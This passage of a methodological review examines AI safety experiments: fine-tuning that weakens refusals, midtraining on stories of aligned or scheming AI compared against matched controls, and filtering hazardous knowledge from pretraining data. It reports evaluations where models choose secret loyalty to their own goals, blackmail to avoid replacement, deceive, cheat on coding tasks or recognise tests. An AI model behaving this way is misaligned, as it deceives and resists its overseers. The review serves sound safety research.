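Hindi training looks almost three times as damaging for Gemma as for Llama when each is compared with its starting model. Using Hindi has about the same effect on both when each is compared with its English-trained control. Most of the damage to Gemma also occurs with English data, while most of the damage to Llama does not.

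Qwen's large drop is probably not a gain in safety, because the fine-tuned model also complied with fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general abilities were collapsing. After five passes of training, compliance with unsafe requests often fell to zero across the models in the study, and they attribute this to collapse as well.

The language of the test can also reverse the result. The Llama model trained in Hindi complied with more unsafe requests in English but fewer in Hindi, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. With a gentler LoRA setting, the Hindi rate rose slightly, to 25.3%. When Gemma-3-1B was trained in Portuguese, its compliance rate on unsafe Portuguese requests rose from 17.7% to 60.3%. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between these changes and changes in general ability, so a developer cannot rely on an ordinary capability test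 to detect them.

### Does harmless fine-tuning still weaken safety?

The 2023 finding holds much more for some kinds of data than for others. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable* tests seven chat models, with three LoRA runs per model on each dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and training on Dolly did so in 18, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points for each dataset. Task-specific datasets mostly left harmful compliance within a few points of the starting model's. The exception was GSM8K, which raised it by 23 to 35 points in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. Full fine-tuning weakened safety more than LoRA did.

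Other experiments show larger losses. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from aligned models that gave almost no unsafe answers. Full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to as much as 85.7%. LoRA reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew. Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to refusal. In support, they found that starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without retraining.

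Task data aren't always harmless either. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions substantially weakened refusals. After training on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 34.5–39.5% of harmful requests. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the average harmfulness of both 8-billion-parameter models ended close to where it started, and Qwen-4B generally became safer.

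The starting rates explain some of this disagreement. Llama-2-7b-Chat began at 0.3% in 2023, so it could hardly improve, while Qwen-4B began at 27.0% and could improve much more.

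## Training on documents about AI behaviour, against token-matched controls

Language models learn about AI from web text, much of which describes AI systems that deceive people or escape human control. Researchers worry that a model might learn from such text how an AI behaves and then act the same way, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Several teams tested this in 2026 by adding documents about badly or well behaved AI systems to a model's training before it learned to act as an assistant. The added text can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that much training might change a model's behaviour whatever the text is about. The starting checkpoint is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of what the documents say about AI.

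### Matching the amount of training

A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a language model, in arithmetic operations, at

6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens therefore needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. By this estimate, a treated model and its control need equal computation if they share an architecture and train on the same number of tokens. The estimate ignores the extra computation that long passages need, so the two models should also train on pieces of text of the same length.

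A control that reads only general text can match the treated model's total tokens or its general-text tokens, but not both. Suppose the treated model reads 100 million tokens of documents about AI behaviour mixed with 100 million tokens of general text. A control that reads 200 million tokens of general text gets the same computation but twice as much general text, while one that reads 100 million gets the same general text but half the training.

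Models with equal computation can still differ in other ways that affect behaviour:

- The added text may bring up a new topic. Documents about AI raise the subject of AI, quite apart from whether the AI in them behaves well.
- The format may differ. A news article does not train a model in the same way as a question with an answer.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, usually falls towards zero by the end of training. An extra stage may raise it again, which can disturb the model whatever it reads.
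- Later training may shrink, enlarge or reverse a difference between the models.

An opposite-content control accounts for both topic and format. Its training documents are of the same kinds and describe the same situations, but the AI in them makes the opposite choice.

Without matching, even a large difference is hard to interpret. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that link AI with compassion for animals, and another on questions with compassionate answers. The first scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning and the second 40%. But the first had learned from about 27 times as many tokens (5.12 million against 0.19 million), because training on questions and answers usually counts only the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore call this a comparison of whole training pipelines,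 not of data formats. The first model's advantage also disappeared after both models were trained on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples.

### Stories added during pretraining

In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues published *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One received documents in which AI systems misbehave, and the other received documents in which they behave well.

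The evaluation used 4,174 questions written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned option. Before post-training, it was 45% for the unfiltered model, 31% for the filtered model, 51% for the model trained with misalignment documents and 9% for the model trained with alignment documents.

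Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. They also trained versions with the documents included only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives misalignment rates on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The last two columns, in percentage points, are calculated from the published rates.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training | Difference from unfiltered, before | Difference from unfiltered, after |
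|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 44.7% | 34.9% | – | – |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | −13.8 | −4.1 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | +6.1 | −8.0 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | +22.5 | +9.7 |
| Misalignment, extra stage | 73.5% | 45.7% | +28.8 | +10.8 |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | −35.5 | −21.7 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | −38.7 | −10.7 |
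| Alignment, extra stage | 0.9% | 15.2% | −43.8 | −19.7 |

Before post-training, the model that saw misalignment documents throughout training was 6 points more misaligned than the unfiltered model, but afterwards it was 8 points less misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The reversal did not happen when the documents came late, so their effect depends on when the model sees them and when researchers test it.

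The effect of post-training would look very different if each model were measured from its own starting checkpoint. Post-training improved the model trained on misalignment documents by 24 points and made the model trained on alignment documents 4 points worse, though the second model still behaved better. The second model started at 9.2%, so it had little room to improve. Tice and colleagues attribute its decline to post-training data that target misuse by people rather than the deception and power-seeking their questions test.

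Each question has two options, so a model that guesses would have a misalignment rate of about 50%. A model that always picks the first option would also score 50%, because Tice and colleagues ask every question in both orders. The 50.8% for the model with misalignment documents throughout is therefore no evidence that it prefers misaligned actions, and the unfiltered model's 44.7% is not far from 50%. The late versions, at 67.2% and 73.5%, do show a preference for misaligned actions.

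#### How well the four models match

The two models with added documents were trained on 555.5 billion tokens and the other two on 550 billion. An extra 1% of training is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop in misalignment. The two document models were also trained on the same number of tokens as each other, yet their misalignment rates differ by 41.6 points before post-training and 13.7 points after it.

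Other mismatches may matter more. Filtering removed about 9% of the web text, and Tice and colleagues replaced it by repeating some of the rest, so the filtered model was trained on the same number of tokens but less unique text. The unfiltered model came from an earlier project on removing dangerous knowledge, and its training data was in a different order from that of the models with documents throughout. Each model was trained only once because pretraining is expensive, so the published error bars cover variation between eight prompt wordings, not between training runs.

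The midtraining-only versions make a cleaner comparison because they start from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model. The other versions had an extra stage that the unfiltered model did not. After the learning rate had fallen to zero, Tice and colleagues raised it again and trained these versions on another billion tokens, half from documents about AI behaviour. But models trained on either kind of document went through this stage, and they ended up 72.6 points apart before post-training, so extra training alone can't have moved them in opposite directions.

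The documents also closely matched the test, as Tice and colleagues generated thousands for each of the 2,671 article questions. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. On these, before post-training, the misalignment rate was 40% with or without misalignment documents throughout training. Alignment documents still cut it to 6%, so their effect did not come only from memorised answers.

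The opposite-content control also helps in interpreting the safety tax. Average accuracy on seven tests of ability was 49% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the model trained with alignment documents throughout, which Tice and colleagues report as a tax of up to 4 points. The model trained with misalignment documents scored 46%, so most of the loss seems to come from the synthetic text or the new data order rather than from the content about good behaviour.

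### The same stories in a stronger model

Multiple-choice questions about a fictional AI are very different from real tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents with harder evaluations, on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. After pretraining, one copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of alignment documents, a second was trained on a similar amount of misalignment documents, and a third skipped this step. All three were then trained to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training that might hide the effect of the documents. The three copies performed about equally well on science and programming tests.

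The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions that Tice and colleagues wrote, with the model trained on alignment documents doing best and the one trained on misalignment documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the original models had, so a ceiling effect may partly explain the smaller differences.

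OpenAI also ran seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. On all seven, both models trained on the documents scored at least as well as the model trained without them. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five. The model trained on alignment documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misalignment documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

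The opposite-content control splits the apparent benefit in two:

alignment − neither = (alignment − misalignment) + (misalignment − neither)

On most of the chat tests, the first bracket is close to zero, so documents about scheming AI systems provide about the same advantage over no documents, if any, as the alignment documents do. How the documents portrayed AI hardly mattered on those tests. A researcher with only the first and third models could have missed this and reported that stories about good AI make models better behaved.

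The benefit shared by both sets of documents may still be real. OpenAI suggests that both make alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. A developer who only wants a better behaved model would have reason to keep such a benefit whatever its cause, so the right baseline for that decision is the model trained on neither set.

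The model without documents is a weaker baseline for testing the explanation, because it was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would help separate the effect of the documents' subject from the effect of extra training. Another possibility, which OpenAI raises for future work, is that the documents teach models to recognise tests. Both document models would then score better on tests without behaving better elsewhere, and comparing them with a model trained on unrelated text would not reveal this.

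The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in simulated work as agents, which included coding tasks that could be solved only by cheating, and their ranking changed from one evaluation to the next. Further reinforcement learning improved behaviour on all the chat tests except the blackmail scenario, and OpenAI concludes that this training mattered more than the documents on both chat and agentic tests. The experiment used only one collection of fictional scenarios at only one point in training, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

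### Unrelated text as the control

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues included a control trained on unrelated text. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow the Charter, a set of fairness rules that never mention price, or choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. They trained one group of models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and the control group only on general text.

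The two sets of documents match unusually closely. One model planned the titles, audiences and summaries without access to either rule, and the same writing model then produced both versions of each document. The sets contain 47,499,984 and 47,499,471 tokens, a difference of 513. The control group is a looser match because the treated models were trained on equal amounts of documents and general text, so a control with the same total gets twice as much general text.

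Baines and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 8,192 example assignments after midtraining and instruction tuning. In the ambiguous examples, the Charter and profit lead to the same choice, so they do not reveal which rule the clerk is following. Other mixtures contained examples that favoured one rule. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two rules disagree. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter after training on 190 million tokens of documents, counting repeats, or on the same amount of general text.

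| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 98% ambiguous, 2% favouring profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| All favouring the Charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

With ambiguous fine-tuning, the models trained on opposite documents are 85 points apart. Relative to the token-matched control, the Charter documents produced a 53-point rise and the profit documents a 32-point fall. Comparing only the two opposite models would have shown the total gap but not how much each set of documents contributed.

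Adding 164 examples favouring profit, 2% of the total, cut the Charter documents' advantage over the control from 53 points to 8. Both rates were then near zero, which left less room for a difference in points. In log-odds, the advantage fell from about 2.7 to 1.0 (recalculated from the published rates), so more than a third of it remained. In the smaller Gemma models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, no clear advantage remained. At their largest doses, they followed the Charter 9% and 5% of the time, against 8% and 10% for their controls.

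#### Rules that fine-tuning left out

The last row of the table can't show any effect of the Charter documents, because fine-tuning on clear examples brought scores to the ceiling without them. Developers hope that midtraining will help with situations their examples don't cover, so Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven deciding rules out of the fine-tuning examples. On cases that turned on those two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after midtraining on the Charter documents and 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. The Charter documents therefore added 34 and 11 points over models with the same fine-tuning, but both models were still far from applying the two rules reliably.

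Some of that gain came from the documents' worked examples, which resemble fine-tuning data. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with the same number of tokens of general description, the gain shrank in both models. They then made the same replacement for every rule, trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the resulting documents and fine-tuned it on ambiguous examples. Charter-following was 65% with worked examples, 37% without them and 22% in the control. About two thirds of the documents' effect therefore depended on worked examples, which a comparison with unrelated text alone could not have shown.

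Another experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to use the others, even though midtraining had covered all of them. The models mostly worked around the rules left out of fine-tuning, but the results looked better at first because they solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used those rules.

#### When the control varies

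Baines and colleagues trained a separate control for most amounts of midtraining, and the controls differ from one another more than you might expect. The next table shows how often the 27-billion-parameter Gemma followed the Charter after ambiguous fine-tuning. The differences are recalculated from the published rates.

| Document tokens | Charter documents | Matched control | Difference in points |
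|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 48% | 40% | +8 |
| 19 million | 46% | 32% | +14 |
| 50 million | 62% | 26% | +36 |
| 190 million | 75% | 43% | +32 |

Increasing the documents from 50 million to 190 million tokens raised the Charter model's score by 13 points, but the effect measured against matched controls fell slightly. A researcher who used the 50-million-token control for both doses would have reported an effect of 49 points at 190 million tokens instead of 32.

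Each rate is measured over 3,000 decisions, so the choice of cases adds about one point of uncertainty. The controls' rates span 17 points, so most of the spread must come from training, either from the different amounts of general text or from chance. One run per cell isn't enough to tell which. The largest experiment, which trained GLM-4.5-Air on a billion tokens of documents, has no control of its own.

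In one comparison, Baines and colleagues did not match token counts. To test reinforcement learning, they added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished Gemma 4 assistant, using changes from 190 million tokens for the Charter model but only 50 million for the control. After reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning, the Charter model followed the Charter only 8 points more often than the control. This suggests midtraining has little influence under this kind of training, but the difference is smaller than the spread among the Gemma 3 controls, and it is unknown how another 140 million tokens would have changed the Gemma 4 control's result.

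The invented setting also let Baines and colleagues control the baseline score, which few safety tests allow. They set the prices so that control models would choose the two rules about equally often, leaving room for documents to shift the choice in either direction.

### Positive results and their baselines

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger benefits. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how its model should behave and why. Li and colleagues, based at Anthropic and its fellows programme, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec and then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed it. The test put each model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it opportunities to prevent this by doing harm. The rates below are the shares of harmful outcomes, and the last two columns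 are calculated from them, in percentage points.

| Model | No spec training | Fine-tuning alone, with reasoning | Documents and fine-tuning | Fall from no spec training | Fall from fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% | 63 | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% | 47 | 7 |

For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone accounts for 40 points of the 47-point drop from 54% to 7%. The documents halve the remaining 14%. Li and colleagues make both baselines clear, but reporting only the full drop would credit the documents with the effect of fine-tuning too.

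Fine-tuning alone is a good baseline for a developer who already has the conversations and is deciding whether to add documents. It is not matched on tokens, because the documents add a training stage (41 million tokens in the experiment that varied the amount of fine-tuning). In their summary, Li and colleagues describe no run that replaced the documents with unrelated text. They did give the control more fine-tuning data, up to 80,000 examples. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning then caught up, but both methods scored so close to zero that the test could no longer show whether the documents still helped.

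Two other experiments by Li and colleagues have tighter controls. In the first, two copies of a small Llama model read documents about different specs and were then fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences. One spec explained the preferences by affordability and the other by loyalty to American products. Each model extended the values in its own spec to unrelated subjects, such as art or politics. The second experiment compared three specs using equal amounts of data. One gave only rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one instead added more detailed rules, matching the explanations in length. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of twisting a safety rule to justify harm was 20% with rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. Because the added rules were as long as the explanations, the advantage of explanations is hard to attribute to extra text.

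#### Does fine-tuning bring the documents out?

The cheese experiment is meant to show that documents and fine-tuning work together. Testing that takes four groups of models, because the documents might change a model's values without any help from the cheese. Baines and colleagues, who reproduced the experiment on six models, calculate

(both) − (fine-tuning only) − (documents only) + (neither)

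This is a difference-in-differences, like the one Nakamura used on activations. A positive result means the documents have more effect on a model that has also had the fine-tuning. Of twelve estimates (two specs for each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five could not be distinguished from zero. The estimates for the Llama model were +0.16 for American loyalty and −0.04 for affordability. For three of the six models, the version trained on the American documents favoured America more without the cheese training than with it.

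In another test, 2% of the fine-tuning examples broke the spec. These examples raised the rate of harmful outcomes in Qwen2.5-32B from 6% to 31% when the model had been midtrained on the spec, and from 44% to 65% when it had only been fine-tuned. The midtrained model's rate rose about fivefold, but the benefit of midtraining fell only from 38 percentage points to 34. On the log-odds scale, the benefit fell proportionally more, from about 2.5 to 1.4. The benefits are recalculated from the published rates.

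The original paper presented the method as more robust than this. Baines and colleagues found that one of its charts started at about 50% harmful outcomes with no bad examples, while another showed 5% for the same condition. They measured 3.3% when they tested the released model. A curve that starts at 50% has little room to rise, since a model with no spec training is at about 70%, so it will look flat even if the bad examples have a large effect.

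#### Values from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and lengthen the training text by 0.55%. The main baselines are Vanilla, a model trained without reflections, and Filtered, a model that does not learn from harmful documents. For the Filtered model, Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in place but excluded them from learning. This preserves the order of the data and the computation, though the model learns from fewer tokens. Tice and colleagues instead filled the gap left by filtering with repeated text.

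Models trained with reflections from the start followed the written values more closely than both baselines, made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike the training data, and resisted attempts to talk them into harmful answers. All models had the same post-training, but it was not neutral because it contained answers written with similar reflections, to connect the assistant with the voice in the pretraining text. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers instead, the benefits shrank.

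To test timing, a second treated model was trained on the same reflections only near the end of pretraining. Its resistance to manipulation was at least as good, but its choices in the dilemmas did not improve. The early version's advantage over the late version on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion.

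The early and late versions learned from exactly the same tokens, but the late version used roughly 11% more computation (this estimate is not from the paper). It had to process the annotated documents, about 55 billion tokens, again as context for the reflections. The late version still did worse on the dilemmas, so the extra computation cannot explain the early version's advantage.

### Choosing and paying for a control

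| Baseline | What the difference measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No added documents | The whole effect of the extra step, including the additional training | OpenAI; Li and colleagues |
| Equal tokens of unrelated text | The effect of the documents' subject, format and message together | Baines and colleagues |
| Equal tokens with the opposite message | The gap between the two messages, with subject and format held fixed | Tice and colleagues; OpenAI; Baines and colleagues |
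| The same documents at another stage | The effect of timing | Minder and colleagues |

A developer deciding whether to add a midtraining stage can start with the first baseline, because it captures the stage's full effect. The second shows whether cheaper, ordinary text would have done as well. The third, the opposite-content control, tests the claim behind self-fulfilling misalignment, that a model imitates the AI described in its training data. This control can mislead if both sets of documents shift behaviour in the same direction. Tice and colleagues trained one model with alignment documents throughout and another with misalignment documents throughout, and after post-training both were less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The alignment documents beat the misalignment documents by 13.7 points but beat no documents by 21.7, so a researcher with only the opposite-content control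 would have underestimated their effect.

Cost limits how many of these controls a team can run. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models took about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, so another control trained from scratch costs as much as another treated model. Controls that branch off late in training are far cheaper. If cost scales with tokens, redoing the 50-billion-token midtraining would cost about $3,200, and a control for the extra one-billion-token stage about $60, plus post-training in each case. At those prices, a team could afford several runs each of a control trained on unrelated text and one trained on opposite content.

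A control run late in training takes less compute, but it is a poor test of claims about early training. In Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, the benefit appeared only when the reflections were included from the start, and most of it would not have shown up at the smaller scale. Researchers have to run pretraining again to find out what a model learns from stories included throughout it.

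## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by removing documents about it from the pretraining data. To measure the filter's effect, researchers need to compare the model with a second one trained from scratch on unfiltered data, with the same architecture and settings. The filtered model's own starting checkpoint is not a useful baseline because its weights are random, so the comparison would measure everything the model learned in training and could not isolate the filter's effect.

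A control that branches off late in training to save compute won't work here. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering began. Starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by converting lost knowledge into an equivalent loss of compute.

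### What the filtered model reads instead

The filtered and unfiltered models cannot match in every other way, because researchers must either train the filtered model on less data or replace the removed documents with other text.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) drew its filtered data from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Its filtered models reached that total by training on some of the remaining text twice. One filtered version also received other scientific documents in midtraining to replace those the filter had removed.

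The measured effect therefore reflects both the removal of documents and their replacement. The version with the extra scientific documents scored 54.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 47.1% for the unfiltered model. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have caused this gain. The replacement text may have helped, but the gain may also be smaller than it looks, because another table in the same paper lists the unfiltered model's score as 51.9%.

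Rathi and Radford did not add other data to make up for what they filtered out. Besides filtering whole documents, they filtered individual tokens, such as the medical words in an otherwise unrelated article. They either left those tokens in the input without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder. Minder and colleagues treated harmful documents similarly in their Filtered baseline.

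### One drop, three percentages

To remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to score each document for harmful content. They discarded documents that scored above a threshold, then trained one model on the rest and another on unfiltered data. They tested both on WMDP, a public set of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where guessing would give 25% accuracy. At the threshold they highlight, accuracy was 33.7±0.4% without the filter and 30.8±0.4% with it.

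| Way of stating the drop | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 33.7 − 30.8 | 2.9 percentage points |
| Relative to the unfiltered score | 2.9 / 33.7 | 8.6% |
| Relative to the above-chance score | 2.9 / (33.7 − 25) | 33% |

Chen and colleagues lead with the 33% but also give both accuracies and the chance level, so readers can work out the other two figures. The 8.6% is the least useful of the three because, even if the filter had removed all the relevant knowledge, guessing would have kept the score at about 25%, and the relative drop would have been only 26%.

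The formula for the above-chance score follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k) × c

which gives k = (a − c)/(1 − c). To find how much knowledge survived the filter, divide the filtered model's k by the unfiltered model's. The 1 − c cancels, leaving

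score = (t − c)/(b − c)

where t is the filtered model's accuracy and b is the unfiltered model's. Here the score is 5.8/8.7, or 0.67, so the filtered model has lost 33%. Chen and colleagues use this score for all their multiple-choice tests. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means accuracy no better than guessing.

On the same assumptions, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%. The filter had little to remove because even the unfiltered model had learned few of the answers.

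#### A small denominator

The denominator of 8.7 points magnifies the drop and the noise alike. An error of one point in the filtered model's accuracy changes the result by 11.5 points. If the ± figures are independent standard errors, the standard error of the share lost is approximately

(0.4 / 8.7) × √(1 + 0.67²) = 5.5 points

The result is then 33% ± 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 44%, which is not in the original post. There is little doubt that the score dropped, since the 2.9-point difference is about five times its standard error. But reporting only "33%" makes the size of the drop as a share of the above-chance score look much more certain than it is.

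The next table applies the same 2.9-point drop to other starting accuracies, with the same error of 0.4 points on each accuracy. Only the 33.7% row uses real data.

| Unfiltered accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Share of above-chance score lost | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.0% | 62.1% | 7.3% | 1.4 |
| 45.0% | 42.1% | 14.5% | 2.6 |
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 33.3% | 5.5 |
| 29.0% | 26.1% | 72.5% | 10.4 |

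Chen and colleagues do not define their ± figures, and 0.4 points looks too small to be the usual sampling error. At an accuracy of about 33%, a standard error that small would require about 14,000 questions, and WMDP has fewer than 4,000. The figures may instead be the spread between repeated tests of the same models. In that case, the interval above omits uncertainty from the choice of questions and from random variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

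The choice of threshold may also make the result look better than it is, as the choice of checkpoint may have done for SafeLoRA. Chen and colleagues tried several filters at several thresholds, and highlighted a setting at which hazardous knowledge fell and no harmless test showed a significant loss. Results varied between filters, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly when they combined their small classifier with a second check by a much larger model. They suggest that the larger model, which had done best on synthetic documents, was less suited to real ones.

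### Equal scores with different meanings

Chen and colleagues plot hazardous knowledge against several measures of usefulness. For science, mathematics and general knowledge they use the above-chance formula. For prose and computer code they use perplexity, where lower is better, and convert it with a different formula:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter)

Subtracting the ratio from 2 makes higher scores better and gives an unchanged model a score of 1, as in the multiple-choice formula. Other scores are not comparable between the two formulas. A multiple-choice score of 0.95 means that the model lost 5% of its above-chance accuracy, while a prose score of 0.95 means that its perplexity rose by 5%.

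A score of 0 also means different things on the two scales. The multiple-choice score reaches 0 when the model does no better than guessing, but the prose score reaches 0 when the model's perplexity is twice its twin's, which is still far from total ignorance. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000. If its twin's perplexity were 10, the model's prose score would be −4,998.

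A reader therefore cannot compare distances along the two axes. If a filter lowered a model's hazard score by 0.33 and its prose score by 0.03, the safety benefit would not necessarily be eleven times as large as the harm to its prose.

### When chance is the wrong floor

A test score near chance cannot show whether a model knows a little or nothing. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guesses every answer will score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. A model that knows 2% of the answers and guesses the rest will average 26.5%, only about one standard error higher.

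O'Brien and colleagues left more room for scores to drop than Chen and colleagues had. They trained their unfiltered model until it scored above 50% on the biology part of WMDP, then used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions. Their "strong" filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it discarded such a document only if a second classifier also flagged it.

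The researchers tested the models in two formats, ordinary multiple choice and cloze. In cloze, they never showed the model the options together. They measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice. The last two columns are recalculated from the published scores, with chance at 25%.

| Biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Above-chance score lost, strong | Above-chance score lost, weak |
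|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46% | 42% |
| Multiple choice, 868 that are harder to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Cloze, 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 105% | 84% |

The strong filter appears to remove about half of the model's knowledge in the multiple-choice format and all of it in the cloze format. The 105% figure is above 100% because the filtered model scored slightly below chance, which is within the noise. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the project, reports that the best filters brought WMDP scores close to random chance. That describes the cloze results well, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 16 points above 25%.

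Part of that remaining score comes from clues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest option would score 46% on the full set. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left the 868 in the table.

Even on those 868 questions, 25% is probably too low a floor. The three models still got 27% to 34% of them right without seeing the questions, as recalculated from the published figures. If the floor is the best of those scores, 33.5%, the strong filter removed 88% of the relevant knowledge (also a recalculation) instead of 47%. But the model that scored 33.5% has 70 billion parameters, so it may exploit clues better than the filtered models do. A better floor would be each twin's own score when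 it sees only the options.

The same problem could affect Anthropic's result. If a model with no hazardous knowledge could score 28% on the WMDP questions by exploiting clues, the 2.9-point drop would be 51% of the score above that baseline, not 33% of the score above chance.

#### Checks on the twins

A filter might also remove exam-like text and leave the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on the same set of about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened for the listed terms. This is the same equal practice proposed for the reinforcement learning papers. Both models improved by about 2 points on the harder biology questions, and the gap between them remained just under 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore does not explain the gap.

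Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of filters, and these scored within 3 points of one another in each format, well below the unfiltered model. But all four were compared with the same unfiltered model, so an unusually good or bad training run for that model would shift every result in the same direction. Training a second unfiltered model would have been expensive, as the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total.

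O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted later retraining on the missing subject better than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining, and Rathi and Radford found the same. Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, so a low score on these questions measures only what the model remembers.

### Measuring lost knowledge as lost computation

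Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models large enough to show dangerous abilities were beyond their budget. Even on medical exams, their unfiltered models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters scored too low to show whether filtering had any effect.

They then used loss, which pretraining reduces. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Exam accuracy stops distinguishing small gaps in knowledge from large ones when it falls to chance, but loss has no chance level.

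A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford ask how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of increasing size, and record each one's training computation C and its loss L on medical text.
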